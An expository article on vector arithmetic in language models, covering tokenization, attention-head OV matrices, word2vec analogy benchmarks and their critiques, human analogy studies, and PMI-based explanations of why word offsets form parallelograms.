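# Vector arithmetic in concept and token subspaces of language models

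## Tokens, hidden states and attention heads

A large language model is a neural network that reads a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The network represents each piece of text as a vector, an ordered list of typically several thousand numbers. Vector arithmetic means adding and subtracting these vectors to see whether the results reflect relations between words. In the usual example, the vector for "Athens", minus the vector for "Greece", plus the vector for "China", should be close to the vector for "Beijing". The idea predates today's models and comes from networks built to produce one good vector per word. A language model builds its vectors to predict text, and they contain much information besides meaning.

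In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) use the word "boat" to illustrate the difficulty. A boat floats on water, carries people, and moves by sail or engine. "Boat" is also a singular common noun in lower-case English letters, starts with a b, and rhymes with "coat". All of this can help a model predict text, since the next line may belong to a story about a lake or to a nursery rhyme. But comparing "boat" with "water" requires only the meaning, which is mostly irrelevant to finding a rhyme. Both kinds of information sit in the same list of numbers. They may occupy separable parts of that list, so that one fixed operation could extract the meaning and drop the spelling, or the model may have blended them in a way that no simple operation can undo.

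Feucht and colleagues worked with Llama-2-7b, a model with about 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. It is small and old by 2026 standards, but this kind of work requires access to a model's weights, and anyone can download Llama-2-7b's. Its sizes also make a convenient example.

### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Llama 2 uses the same 32,000-token vocabulary as its predecessor (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). This vocabulary comes from byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer words are split according to frequency rather than meaning. For example, the slides *Concept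 Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) show "cardinals" split into "card" and "inals". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which is "north" or "east". The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens with a capital H and four without.

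The model turns each token into a vector by looking it up in an embedding table, which has one row per token. In Llama-2-7b, the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, according to the printout of the architecture in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025). Doing arithmetic directly on these rows as if they were word vectors cannot work for much of the language, because many words are split into several tokens and have no row of their own. If "cardinals" is split into "card" and "inals", the table has a row for each fragment but none for the word, and the row for "card" is the same whether the text is about poker, birds or bishops. Adding the two rows doesn't solve the problem, because a word's meaning often has nothing to do with the meanings of its fragments, as when "patrolling" is split into "pat" and "rolling". A bigger vocabulary would help only partly, since names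 like "New York City" span several words.

A concept here is the meaning of a whole word or name, however many tokens spell it. Its vector therefore has to come from deeper in the model, after the model has been able to combine information from those tokens.

### Layers and the residual stream

Llama-2-7b passes the embedding rows through 32 layers, which researchers usually number from 0 to 31. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on:

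vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every token position has one, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A hidden state is the value of the sum at one token position and one layer. After the last layer, another matrix converts the hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to make its prediction.

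So "the model's vector for this word" is ambiguous until someone specifies a position and a layer. "I hear the cardinals" has five tokens on the split above. Counting one hidden state per layer, Llama-2-7b produces 5 × 32 = 160 hidden states for it, each with 4,096 numbers. The model reads from left to right, so the hidden state at "card" cannot contain anything about the "inals" that follows, while the hidden state at "inals" can draw on both fragments. Models appear to gather a word's meaning at its last token.

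Elhage and colleagues draw two consequences from the additive design that bear on the boat question. First, what one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a single hidden state can hold spelling from the embedding table alongside meaning from the layers after it. Second, because the layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour, setting aside a rescaling step discussed below. There is therefore no special reason to expect an individual coordinate of a hidden state, such as number 17, to stand for anything. If meaning does occupy a part of the hidden state, that part may lie at an angle to all the coordinate axes rather than form a block of coordinates such as the first thousand.

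### Distance, subspaces and rank

Defining a slanted "part" of a vector takes a little linear algebra, most of which can be shown with two coordinates. Vectors add and subtract coordinate by coordinate, so (3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3) and (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1). The offset between two related words is the difference between their vectors, or the arrow from one to the other.

Closeness has two common measures. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, so that (1, 2) and (4, 6) lie √(9 + 16) = 5 apart. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

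cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates, then add the results) and |a| is the length of a. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Distance and cosine similarity can disagree about which neighbour is nearest. For example, (4, 3) is closer to (3, 4) than (6, 8) is, at a distance of 1.4 compared with 5, but (6, 8) has the higher cosine similarity with (3, 4), at 1 compared with 0.96. Experimenters who score answers by nearest neighbour therefore have to choose the measure in advance.

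A subspace is a flat region of the vector space that contains the origin. Adding two vectors in a subspace, or rescaling one, always gives another vector in it. In three-dimensional space, the lines and planes through the origin are subspaces. In the plane, the line of all points (t, 2t) is a subspace, but the parallel line of points (t, 2t + 1) is not, because it misses the origin.

A linear map is a function that respects addition and rescaling, and multiplication by a matrix always has this property. One example sends (x, y, z) to (x, y, 0) and so flattens a room onto its floor. For any linear map M and any three word vectors,

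M(a − b + c) = Ma − Mb + Mc

Transforming the word vectors and then doing the arithmetic therefore gives the same vector as doing the arithmetic first and transforming the result. However, the map can change which candidate lies nearest to that vector.

The slides illustrate the boat question this way, with countries and capitals on a "semantic plane" and the first letter of each name along a separate axis. An example with invented numbers shows why the extra axis could matter. The first coordinate stands for the country, the second for whether the name is a capital, and the third for the alphabetical position of its first letter.

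| Word | Country | Capital | First letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Greece | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Beijing | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| China | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Athens − Greece + China comes to (2, 1, −3). This point is 5 away from Beijing but only about 4.5 from Athens, so the analogy fails. Its first two coordinates match Beijing's, however, and the two points coincide once a map sets the third coordinate of each to zero. Feucht, Wallace and Bau suspect that similar interference occurs in real hidden states. Testing this is harder than the toy example suggests, because the coordinates of a real hidden state aren't labelled and researchers have to find the map.

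The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions it preserves. The map onto the floor has rank 2 because it loses only height. Adding maps can produce a map of higher rank. For example, the maps from (x, y) to (x, 0) and from (x, y) to (0, y) each have rank 1, but their sum returns every vector unchanged and has rank 2.

### What an attention head reads and writes

Many of the linear maps in a trained model belong to its attention heads, which copy transformed information from earlier token positions to the current one. Llama-2-7b has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues split a head's computation into two parts that researchers can study separately.

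One half of the attention head determines how much the head takes from each position. The head multiplies the hidden state at the current position by a query matrix to get a query, and multiplies the hidden states at that position and all earlier ones by a key matrix to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for each position, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. If one weight is near 1, the head takes almost everything from that position.

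The other half settles what the head writes. A value matrix V compresses each hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 128, a size known as the head dimension (4,096 divided among 32 heads). The head averages these short vectors according to the attention weights, and an output matrix O expands the average to 4,096 numbers again. Writing xⱼ for the hidden state at position j, and wⱼ for the weight on it, the two halves together give

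head output = sum over j of wⱼ · O V xⱼ

The product OV is the head's OV matrix. It has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, but its rank is at most 128 because its output is computed from only 128 intermediate numbers. The attention weights determine how much each position contributes, but not which information the head copies from it. Feucht's slides illustrate this with a thought experiment in which all the attention is forced onto one word, so the head adds OV times that word's hidden state to the stream.

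A small example shows how a head loses information. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the head dimension is 1. V turns (x, y) into the single number x + 2y, and O turns a number n into (3n, n). The hidden states (1, 1) and (3, 0) both become 3 and then (9, 3), because V maps the difference between them to zero. A head in Llama-2-7b loses at least 3,968 of 4,096 independent directions in this way, so its OV matrix keeps only a small part of the hidden state. If a head reliably copied one kind of information about a word, its OV matrix would be a sensible place to look for the subspace that holds that information.

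Two details of Llama 2 complicate the formula slightly. First, the model normalises each hidden state before passing it to the attention heads, dividing it by the typical magnitude of its coordinates and then multiplying each coordinate by a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues fold the constants from a similar step into the neighbouring matrices. Doing the same here leaves a single scaling factor for each hidden state, which changes its length but not its direction. Second, groups of heads share keys and values in the larger Llama 2 models. Touvron and colleagues did not use that arrangement in the 7-billion-parameter version, where each head has its own value matrix.

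### The induction pattern

An induction head raises the probability that token B follows token A if B followed A earlier in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers produce this effect. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of the first "sat" also holds information about "cat". At the second "cat", the later head attends to the position with the matching information and copies the token there. This works for any A and B, including random tokens, so the heads cannot be relying on phrases memorized from the training data. A word such as "cardinals" can span several tokens, so copying one token at a time suits it less well. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues,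 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy the exact next token, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

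## Analogy tests on word embeddings

Psychologists were solving analogies with vectors forty years before the computer scientists whose test this field still uses. *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (Rumelhart and Abrahamson, 1973) treats a set of concepts, such as animals, as points in a space. In its theory, "a is to b as c is to d" (written a : b :: c : d) is an analogy if the step from a to b has the same length and direction as the step from c to d, so that the four points form a parallelogram. If d is missing, the ideal solution is the point b − a + c. Usually no animal lies exactly at that point, so the theory predicts that people are more likely to choose alternatives closer to it. The paper's two experiments, in which subjects ranked the alternatives for each problem, supported this prediction.

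The positions of the animals came from multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances between them match their measured dissimilarities. This method is practical for a few dozen animals but not for the vocabulary of a language.

### word2vec and its test set

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) learned vectors for up to a million words from ordinary text. They proposed two simple networks, which they later released as word2vec. The continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW) averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle. Skip-gram takes one word and predicts the words around it. Neither network receives any information about capital cities, plurals or other relations.

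Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give Skip-gram's probability that word o appears near word w as

p(o | w) = exp(u_o · v_w) / (sum over all words x of exp(u_x · v_w))

Each word has two vectors, v for when it is the input and u for when it is the word to predict. Training adjusts both to make the neighbours that occur in the text more probable. Computing these probabilities requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, which would be very slow to repeat at every step. Negative sampling avoids this sum by training the network to distinguish a real neighbour from a few randomly drawn words. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. It is less obvious why analogous pairs of words should also have similar vector differences, and there is a mathematical literature on that question.

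To measure how well they line up, the first word2vec paper introduced a test with 14 types of relation, five labeled semantic and nine labeled syntactic. The test combines hand-listed word pairs into questions such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) gives the number of questions of each type. The first five rows are the semantic types.

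| Relation | Example pair | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, common countries | Athens, Greece | 506 |
| Capital, all countries | Astana, Kazakhstan | 4,524 |
| Currency | Angola, kwanza | 866 |
| City and state | Chicago, Illinois | 2,467 |
| Man and woman | brother, sister | 506 |
| Adjective to adverb | apparent, apparently | 992 |
| Opposite | ethical, unethical | 812 |
| Comparative | great, greater | 1,332 |
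| Superlative | easy, easiest | 1,122 |
| Present participle | think, thinking | 1,056 |
| Nationality adjective | Switzerland, Swiss | 1,599 |
| Past tense | walking, walked | 1,560 |
| Plural noun | mouse, mice | 1,332 |
| Plural verb | work, works | 870 |

The test set has 19,544 questions, of which 8,869 are semantic and 10,675 are syntactic. All the semantic questions involve a country, city or state, except for the 506 man-and-woman questions.

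The scoring rule for a : b :: c : ? is

answer = the word x, other than a, b and c, with the highest cos(x, b − a + c)

Only an exact match counts, so a synonym of the expected word is an error. When Mikolov and colleagues trained several networks on the same 320 million words, Skip-gram answered 55% of the semantic and 59% of the syntactic questions correctly. CBOW reached 24% and 64%, and an older recurrent language model 9% and 36%. Their best result was 65.6% overall (66.1% semantic, 65.1% syntactic), from 1,000-dimensional Skip-gram vectors trained on 6 billion words of news. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which suggests that a single pair gives a noisy estimate of its relation.

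The test contains only single words, so it excludes names such as "New York". For the second paper, Mikolov and colleagues found frequent phrases such as "Toronto Maple Leafs" in the text and replaced each with a single unit before training. Their best model, trained on 33 billion words, answered 72% of a separate set of 3,218 phrase analogies correctly. This method cannot be applied to a finished language model, because its tokenizer has already fixed the units. *Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous Word Experts* (2023) illustrates the problem in a comparison of word2vec, the language model BERT, and GloVe, which builds word vectors from counts of which words occur near each other. Only 49% of the 19,544 questions had all four words in every model's vocabulary. Among the semantic questions, which include many place names, the share was 26%.

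### Removing the input words

The first word2vec paper mentions in a parenthesis that the search excludes the words in the question (a, b and c). Linzen tested how much this exclusion affects the results. He used three sets of Skip-gram vectors, trained on web text and Wikipedia, that differed in how many neighbouring words the network predicted. With five neighbours on each side, accuracy was 60% when the question words were excluded. When he included them, the nearest word to b − a + c was c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%, so the right answer came first in at most 2%.

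The scoring rule makes this easy to explain. Suppose that every word vector has length 1. As Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (2014), the rule then amounts to choosing the x with the highest value of

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c)

If x is c, the last term is at its maximum of 1. A few lines of algebra show that the right answer d beats c only if

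|b − a| cos θ > |d − c| / 2

where θ is the angle between the offsets b − a and d − c. If the two offsets are equally long, cos θ has to exceed one half, so the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. Truly parallel offsets of equal length would pass easily. Offsets at 70 degrees fail, but the question can still come out right once the experimenter removes c, provided no other word gets in the way. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) breaks the score into similar terms and reaches the same diagnosis: the offsets in the test are not alike enough to support the arithmetic. Short offsets are not the cause.

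Linzen points out that when a solver is built to exclude the input words from its answers, its success is weaker evidence about the geometry of the vectors. He grants that the exclusion is defensible, since a person would not answer "Oslo" to a question about Oslo either.

He also tested baselines that don't use the offset. With the five-neighbour vectors, the simplest baseline, which returns the nearest neighbour of c, had an accuracy of about 0.24. Another, which returns the word closest to b + c, had an accuracy of about 0.31, compared with 0.60 for the full rule. For plural nouns, the nearest neighbour of c was the right answer 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave 45%. A correct plural is therefore weak evidence that the vectors contain a consistent singular-to-plural offset, because "bananas" may simply be the closest word to "banana".

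The baselines also change the ranking of the three sets of vectors. The set trained with two neighbouring words on each side had the lowest accuracy, 0.53, but it gives the best evidence for consistent offsets because its baselines were only 0.11 and 0.12.

Linzen also reversed the questions. If the offset from city to state is consistent, the offset from state to city is equally consistent, because it is the same vector reversed. But accuracy fell by 0.11 on average. It fell from 0.69 to 0.17 for American cities, where many cities share a state, and from 0.90 to 0.53 for common capitals, where each country has one. The published test asks for the country, while Athens − Greece + China = Beijing asks for the capital, which is the harder direction. Across the 14 question types, the change in accuracy after reversal correlated at 0.72 with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline, so much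 of the drop seems to come from how many words lie close to c.

Levy and Goldberg proposed a different score, which multiplies and divides the similarities:

cos(x, b) · cos(x, c) / cos(x, a)

Suppose one candidate has similarities of 0.1 with b, 0.9 with c and 0.1 with a, and another has 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. The additive rule scores the first higher, 0.9 to 0.8, almost entirely because it is close to c. The multiplicative rule scores the second higher, 1.0 to 0.9. In Linzen's comparison, multiplying raised accuracy by only 0.03 on average, and he still excluded the input words from the candidates.

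### Relations that the offset misses

Averages over the whole test hide large differences between question types. The usual rule scored from 0.13 to 0.90 across Linzen's 14 types. It did well on capitals and comparatives but badly on currencies and adverbs, so both semantic and syntactic questions had successes and failures. Rogers, Drozd and Li, in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that the offset method and two better-performing alternatives all depend on how similar the words already are. They argue against using such analogies as a benchmark.

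The word2vec test covers few relations of meaning. *Parallelograms revisited* (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020) tested a much wider range, using word pairs from ten kinds of relation, including part and whole, cause and purpose, and contrast. Participants saw two pairs at a time and rated how similar the two relationships were on a scale from 1 to 7. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had ratings from 665 participants on 6,200 comparisons. They then correlated the ratings with the cosine similarity between the two pairs' offsets, using word2vec and GloVe vectors.

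This measure worked best for relations between an agent and an instrument it uses, such as "farmer" and "tractor". It failed completely for synonyms ("car" and "auto"), contrasts ("old" and "young") and pairs in which one word names something the other lacks ("harmony" and "discordant"). The failure on synonyms is understandable, because their offsets are all short but have no common direction. Using straight-line distance between offsets instead of cosine helped with two of the three failures, but those relations still did worse than most others. This experiment compares offsets directly and never searches for a nearest word, so removing the input words cannot have affected the results.

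### Whether human analogies form parallelograms

Rumelhart and Abrahamson meant their theory to describe how people reason, so Peterson and colleagues tested it against people's answers. They had 486 participants each complete some of 858 analogies, and collected about 30 answers per analogy. For each analogy, they ranked every word in the vocabulary of word2vec or GloVe by its similarity to b − a + c, and checked how high people's answers ranked. They then repeated the test with words ranked by similarity to c alone.

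Similarity to c alone worked slightly better than the parallelogram rule. Where the two rules ranked a human answer differently, similarity to c placed it higher in 54% of cases with word2vec and 57% with GloVe. The margins were narrow, and the parallelogram did about as well on the most common answer to each question, but a theory of analogy ought to do better than a rule that ignores a and b.

Two further experiments raise a deeper objection to the parallelogram model. The similarity between two offsets is the same whichever comes first, but people's judgements can depend on the order. People gave "angry : smile" followed by "exhausted : run" a mean rating of 4.76, but only 2.36 in the opposite order. Of 500 comparisons, 75 differed significantly by order, compared with about 25 expected by chance. People also rated "nurse : patient :: mother : baby" at 5.55 on a 7-point scale and "mother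 : baby :: frog : tadpole" at 6.35, but "nurse : patient :: frog : tadpole" at only 2.45. A mother both cares for a baby and is its parent, and each of the highly rated analogies uses a different one of these relations. A fixed offset between "mother" and "baby" can't be close to both the nurse-patient and frog-tadpole offsets if those two are far apart. Peterson and colleagues note that the objection applies to vectors that stay the same in every context. A parallelogram model could avoid it by using context-dependent vectors, such as a language model's hidden states.

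The first result may instead reflect that people are poor at producing analogies, even if they recognise good ones. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave 846 of the earlier questions to six language models: GPT-5-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemma-3-27B and two versions of Qwen3. Each model answered each question 40 times. The researchers then had 390 people rate analogies completed by people and by the models on a 7-point scale.

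Raters preferred the completions from five of the six models to the human ones, but the gaps were small, from 0.08 points for Gemma-3-27B to 0.18 for GPT-5-mini. The smaller Qwen3 model showed no significant advantage. Much of the difference came from weak human answers. The most common answer made up 64% of human responses but 85% of the models'. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model had a significant advantage, and two did worse than people.

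The models' answers also fitted parallelograms better than the human answers did. The researchers ranked GloVe's 2.2 million words by similarity to b − a + c, and 86% of the models' answers fell in the top 0.1%, compared with 78% of the human answers. Ranking by similarity to c alone still did better for both groups, at 89% and 84%, so the 2020 finding about which answers get produced still holds. Raters tended to prefer the models' answers when their offsets were more closely parallel to the first pair than those of the human answers, with a standardised regression coefficient of about 0.2. This relationship also held among the most common answers. Greater similarity to c did not help, and in one analysis it slightly reduced the models' advantage. The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because the parallelogram, though a mediocre guide to the answers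 people give, is somewhat better at predicting which analogies they judge to be good.

The parallelograms in these comparisons came from GloVe, so the results do not show that language models find their answers by adding offsets. Liu and colleagues also tested hidden states from every fourth layer of the four open models. Parallelogram alignment there predicted human ratings much less well, with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.09 compared with 0.19 for GloVe. These hidden states came from words presented alone, and putting the words in a full analogy weakened the relationship further. However, the test used whole hidden states, so it does not rule out a subspace in which the offsets are more nearly parallel.

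In their last experiment, Liu and colleagues improved GloVe's analogy results by transforming its space. They trained one transformation, applied to every vector, to bring b − a + c closer to d on 123,454 analogies built from separate word pairs. This raised the rate at which the top-ranked word matched a human answer from 4.8% to 9.8%, and a model's answer from 6.3% to 13.0%. These figures are not directly comparable to word2vec's 65.6%, because people's answers vary, the relations are harder, and Liu and colleagues ranked the full vocabulary, apparently with the input words left in.

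### What a correct answer establishes

A correct answer under the usual rule means that d is closer in direction to b − a + c than any other remaining candidate is. This is hard to achieve among a million words, but with only twenty candidates a rough resemblance may be enough, and a random guess is right 5% of the time. Accuracies from tests with different candidate lists are therefore not comparable.

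Comparing two sets of vectors on the same questions and candidates is fairer, but an improvement can still have more than one cause. A linear map may have raised accuracy by making the offsets more parallel, or by removing information that kept d away from c, such as spelling, so that d became c's nearest neighbour. Running the nearest-neighbour baseline before and after the map would help to distinguish the two. Either change would interest someone looking for a subspace of word meaning, but only the first is evidence that relations correspond to consistent offsets.

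The test also cannot show that a network uses the offsets. Word2vec learns to predict neighbouring words without subtracting one word's vector from another; the experimenter does that after training. To find out whether a language model relies on such directions when it produces text, researchers must change its internal activations and measure the effect on its output.

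## Mathematical explanations of parallel word differences

Word2vec learns only from which words occur near each other, so the parallelograms in its vectors must come from those counts. Let P(i) be the probability that a word drawn at random from the text is i, and P(i, j) the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If the two words occurred independently, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The ratio

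M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))

is above 1 for words that occur together more often than chance and below 1 for words that do so less often. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, or PMI. Suppose that "Athens" is one word in 100,000 and "Greece" one in 50,000. By chance they would make up one nearby pair in 5 billion. If they actually make up one in 10 million, M is 500 and the PMI is about 6.2, using natural logarithms.

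### From counts to offsets

Negative sampling trains word2vec to distinguish real neighbours from random ones, with k random pairs for every real pair. The pair (i, j) turns up among the real pairs at a rate proportional to P(i, j). It turns up among the random pairs at a rate proportional to k P(i)P(j), provided that training picks random words according to their frequency. The ratio of the two rates gives the best possible odds that the pair is real. The network computes the logarithm of these odds as a dot product between the input vector v of one word and the prediction vector u of the other, so an ideal network would have

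v_i · u_j = PMI(i, j) − log k

Levy and Goldberg proved this in 2014. Factorising a table means writing it as a product of narrower tables. Word2vec approximately factorises the table of PMI values (shifted by log k) into the v vectors and the u vectors. The match is only approximate because a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce every entry in a table with a row and a column for each word in the vocabulary.

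Subtracting the equation for word a from the equation for word b removes log k and leaves

(v_b − v_a) · u_j = PMI(b, j) − PMI(a, j) = log( P(j | b) / P(j | a) )

where P(j | b) is the probability of finding j near b. The offset from "man" to "king" therefore records, for every word j, how much more often j occurs near "king" than near "man". The offset from "woman" to "queen" is the same vector if the ratios agree:

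P(j | king) / P(j | man) = P(j | queen) / P(j | woman) for every word j

If "throne" is 50 times as common near "king" as near "man", for example, it must also be 50 times as common near "queen" as near "woman". The creators of GloVe conjectured that analogies correspond to ratios of this kind. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved this for word2vec vectors that match the PMI table exactly, as long as no part of an offset is at right angles to all the u vectors. Their proof does not explain why these ratios should match, even roughly, in ordinary text.

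### A model with two attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose an answer. They treat each word as a list of attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and assume that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. With two attributes,

M(i, j) = (royalty factor) × (gender factor)

In the simplest version, the royalty factor is 1 + s if both words are royal or neither is, and 1 − s if only one is. The gender factor works the same way with its own strength, t. Taking s = 0.6 and t = 0.2 as an example, "king" and "queen" match in royalty but not in gender, so M = 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 and the PMI is 0.25. The full table of PMI values is:

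| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.73 | −1.14 |
| woman | 0.25 | 0.65 | −1.14 | −0.73 |
| king | −0.73 | −1.14 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| queen | −1.14 | −0.73 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Subtracting the "man" row from the "king" row gives about (−1.39, −1.39, 1.39, 1.39). Subtracting "woman" from "queen" gives the same four numbers, so the rows form a parallelogram. This happens because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

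PMI(i, j) = log(royalty factor) + log(gender factor)

Going from "man" to "king" changes only the first term, by an amount that depends on whether j is royal but not on the gender of either word. Going from "woman" to "queen" changes that term by the same amount. Without the logarithm, "king" minus "man" is (−1.44, −0.96, 1.44, 0.96) and "queen" minus "woman" is (−0.96, −1.44, 0.96, 1.44), so the two offsets are similar but not equal.

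The argument holds for any number of attributes. Korchinski and colleagues also work out a version in which an attribute can be neutral, since a word like "table" has no gender. The assumption of independent factors directly implies the ratio condition, so the model is useful mainly for its predictions about shorter vectors and altered text.

### Four observations about real word vectors

Real word vectors are much shorter than a row of the PMI table, so it matters which parts of the table survive compression. The best compression to K numbers per word keeps the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a pattern of numbers across the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue measures how much that pattern contributes to the table. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), models like word2vec learn the top eigenvectors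 of a table close to PMI. In the example, the table of M values has four patterns:

| Pattern | man | woman | king | queen | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Royal | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4s = 2.4 |
| Female | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4t = 0.8 |
| Product of the two | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4st = 0.48 |

A word's vector consists of its entries in the patterns kept, each multiplied by a weight that grows with that pattern's eigenvalue. Korchinski and colleagues use this structure to explain four earlier findings.

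The top eigenvectors of M already separate aspects of meaning. In the model, this happens because s and t are below 1. Their product is therefore smaller than either one, so the patterns for single attributes tend to come first.

Analogies also become more accurate as the vectors include more patterns. With only the first two patterns, "man" and "woman" have identical vectors, as do "king" and "queen". The third pattern separates the words in each pair, and king − man + woman then equals the vector for "queen".

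Third, vectors built from PMI solve analogies better than vectors built from M. Adding the fourth pattern of M spoils the analogy, because its entry for "queen" differs from the value given by arithmetic on the other three words. The computed point is then about 1.4 from "queen" but only 1.1 from "king". The PMI table has only a constant part and one pattern per attribute, so extra dimensions do not spoil the analogy. The problem for M gets worse with many attributes, since the product of two strong attributes can outrank a single weak one. In simulations with eight attributes, PMI vectors solved every analogy once they had eight dimensions. PMI also outperformed M on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

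The last finding rules out a simpler explanation, that the arithmetic works because "king" and "queen" often appear together. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos had removed such pairs from the training text in 2020, and the analogies still worked. In the model, each word has just one partner that differs from it only in gender. With 12 attributes, there are 4,096 words and about 16.8 million entries in the table, so deleting all these pairs changes only 4,096 entries. The change is at most about 64 in size, while the eigenvalues corresponding to the attributes are around 4,096. "King" still differs from "queen" in how often it occurs near all the other words, and these differences produce the offset. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on Wikipedia counts by blanking out the entries for the pairs in each relation, and accuracy fell only slightly.

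Korchinski and colleagues also relaxed the unrealistic assumption that every combination of attributes has a word. When they kept only a random 15% of the 4,096 words, which removed over 97% of the table, the analogies still worked well, even with added noise. The assumption that attributes are independent is harder to relax. If being a capital changes the neighbours of "Washington" and "Beijing" differently, the factors no longer separate and the offsets are no longer parallel. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words with several meanings, such as "bank", complicate the statistics, and that some attributes may form hierarchies.

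### Conditions and error terms

The ratio condition involves every word in the vocabulary. Ethayarajh and colleagues derive another test that uses only the counts for the four words in the analogy, starting from the fact that opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long. They assume an exact factorisation in which each word's u vector is its v vector times a common constant λ. They also assume that every word is equally likely to occur near another copy of itself. The length of an offset then follows from

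λ |v_x − v_y|² = constant − log( P(x | y) P(y | x) )

The logarithm on the right equals PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y), which they call the co-occurrence shifted PMI. For an analogy to hold, this quantity must be the same for both pairs, so that "king" and "queen" predict each other as well as "man" and "woman" do. It must also be the same for "king" and "man" as for "queen" and "woman", the other two sides of the parallelogram.

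Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, objected to an early version of this proof because equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The current version also requires the four points to lie in a plane, but this is still not enough. For example, the steps from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and from (3, 1) to (4, 0) are equally long, as are the other two sides, but the steps are perpendicular. The length conditions are therefore necessary for an analogy but not sufficient without the ratio condition.

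They are still informative in practice. Across the 14 question types of the word2vec test, accuracy was lower where the shifted PMI varied more between word pairs, with a correlation of −0.70. Common capitals had the smallest variance (0.35) and an accuracy of 95.4%, while currencies had the largest (4.01) and an accuracy of 9.2%. A lack of data may be part of the reason. The median capital and country occurred together 3,436.5 times in Wikipedia, compared with 19 times for a currency and its country. Small counts make both the shifted PMI and the vectors noisy, so the failure on currencies doesn't show that the relation is unsuited to a constant offset.

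Allen and Hospedales start from paraphrase instead. In their definition, "king" paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the words that occur near "king" have the same distribution as the words that occur where "man" and "royal" appear together. For an analogy, they compare two sets of two words, {queen, man} and {king, woman}. For every word j,

PMI(queen, j) = PMI(king, j) − PMI(man, j) + PMI(woman, j) + paraphrase error + dependence error

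The paraphrase error is

log( P(j | queen, man) / P(j | king, woman) )

and is zero if j is equally likely near either set. The dependence error is

[σ_j(king, woman) − τ(king, woman)] − [σ_j(queen, man) − τ(queen, man)]

Here τ is the ordinary PMI of the two words, and σ_j is the same quantity calculated only from occurrences near j. The dependence error is zero if the words in each set occur independently, both overall and near each j. It is also zero if the words depend on each other to the same degree in both sets, which is more plausible.

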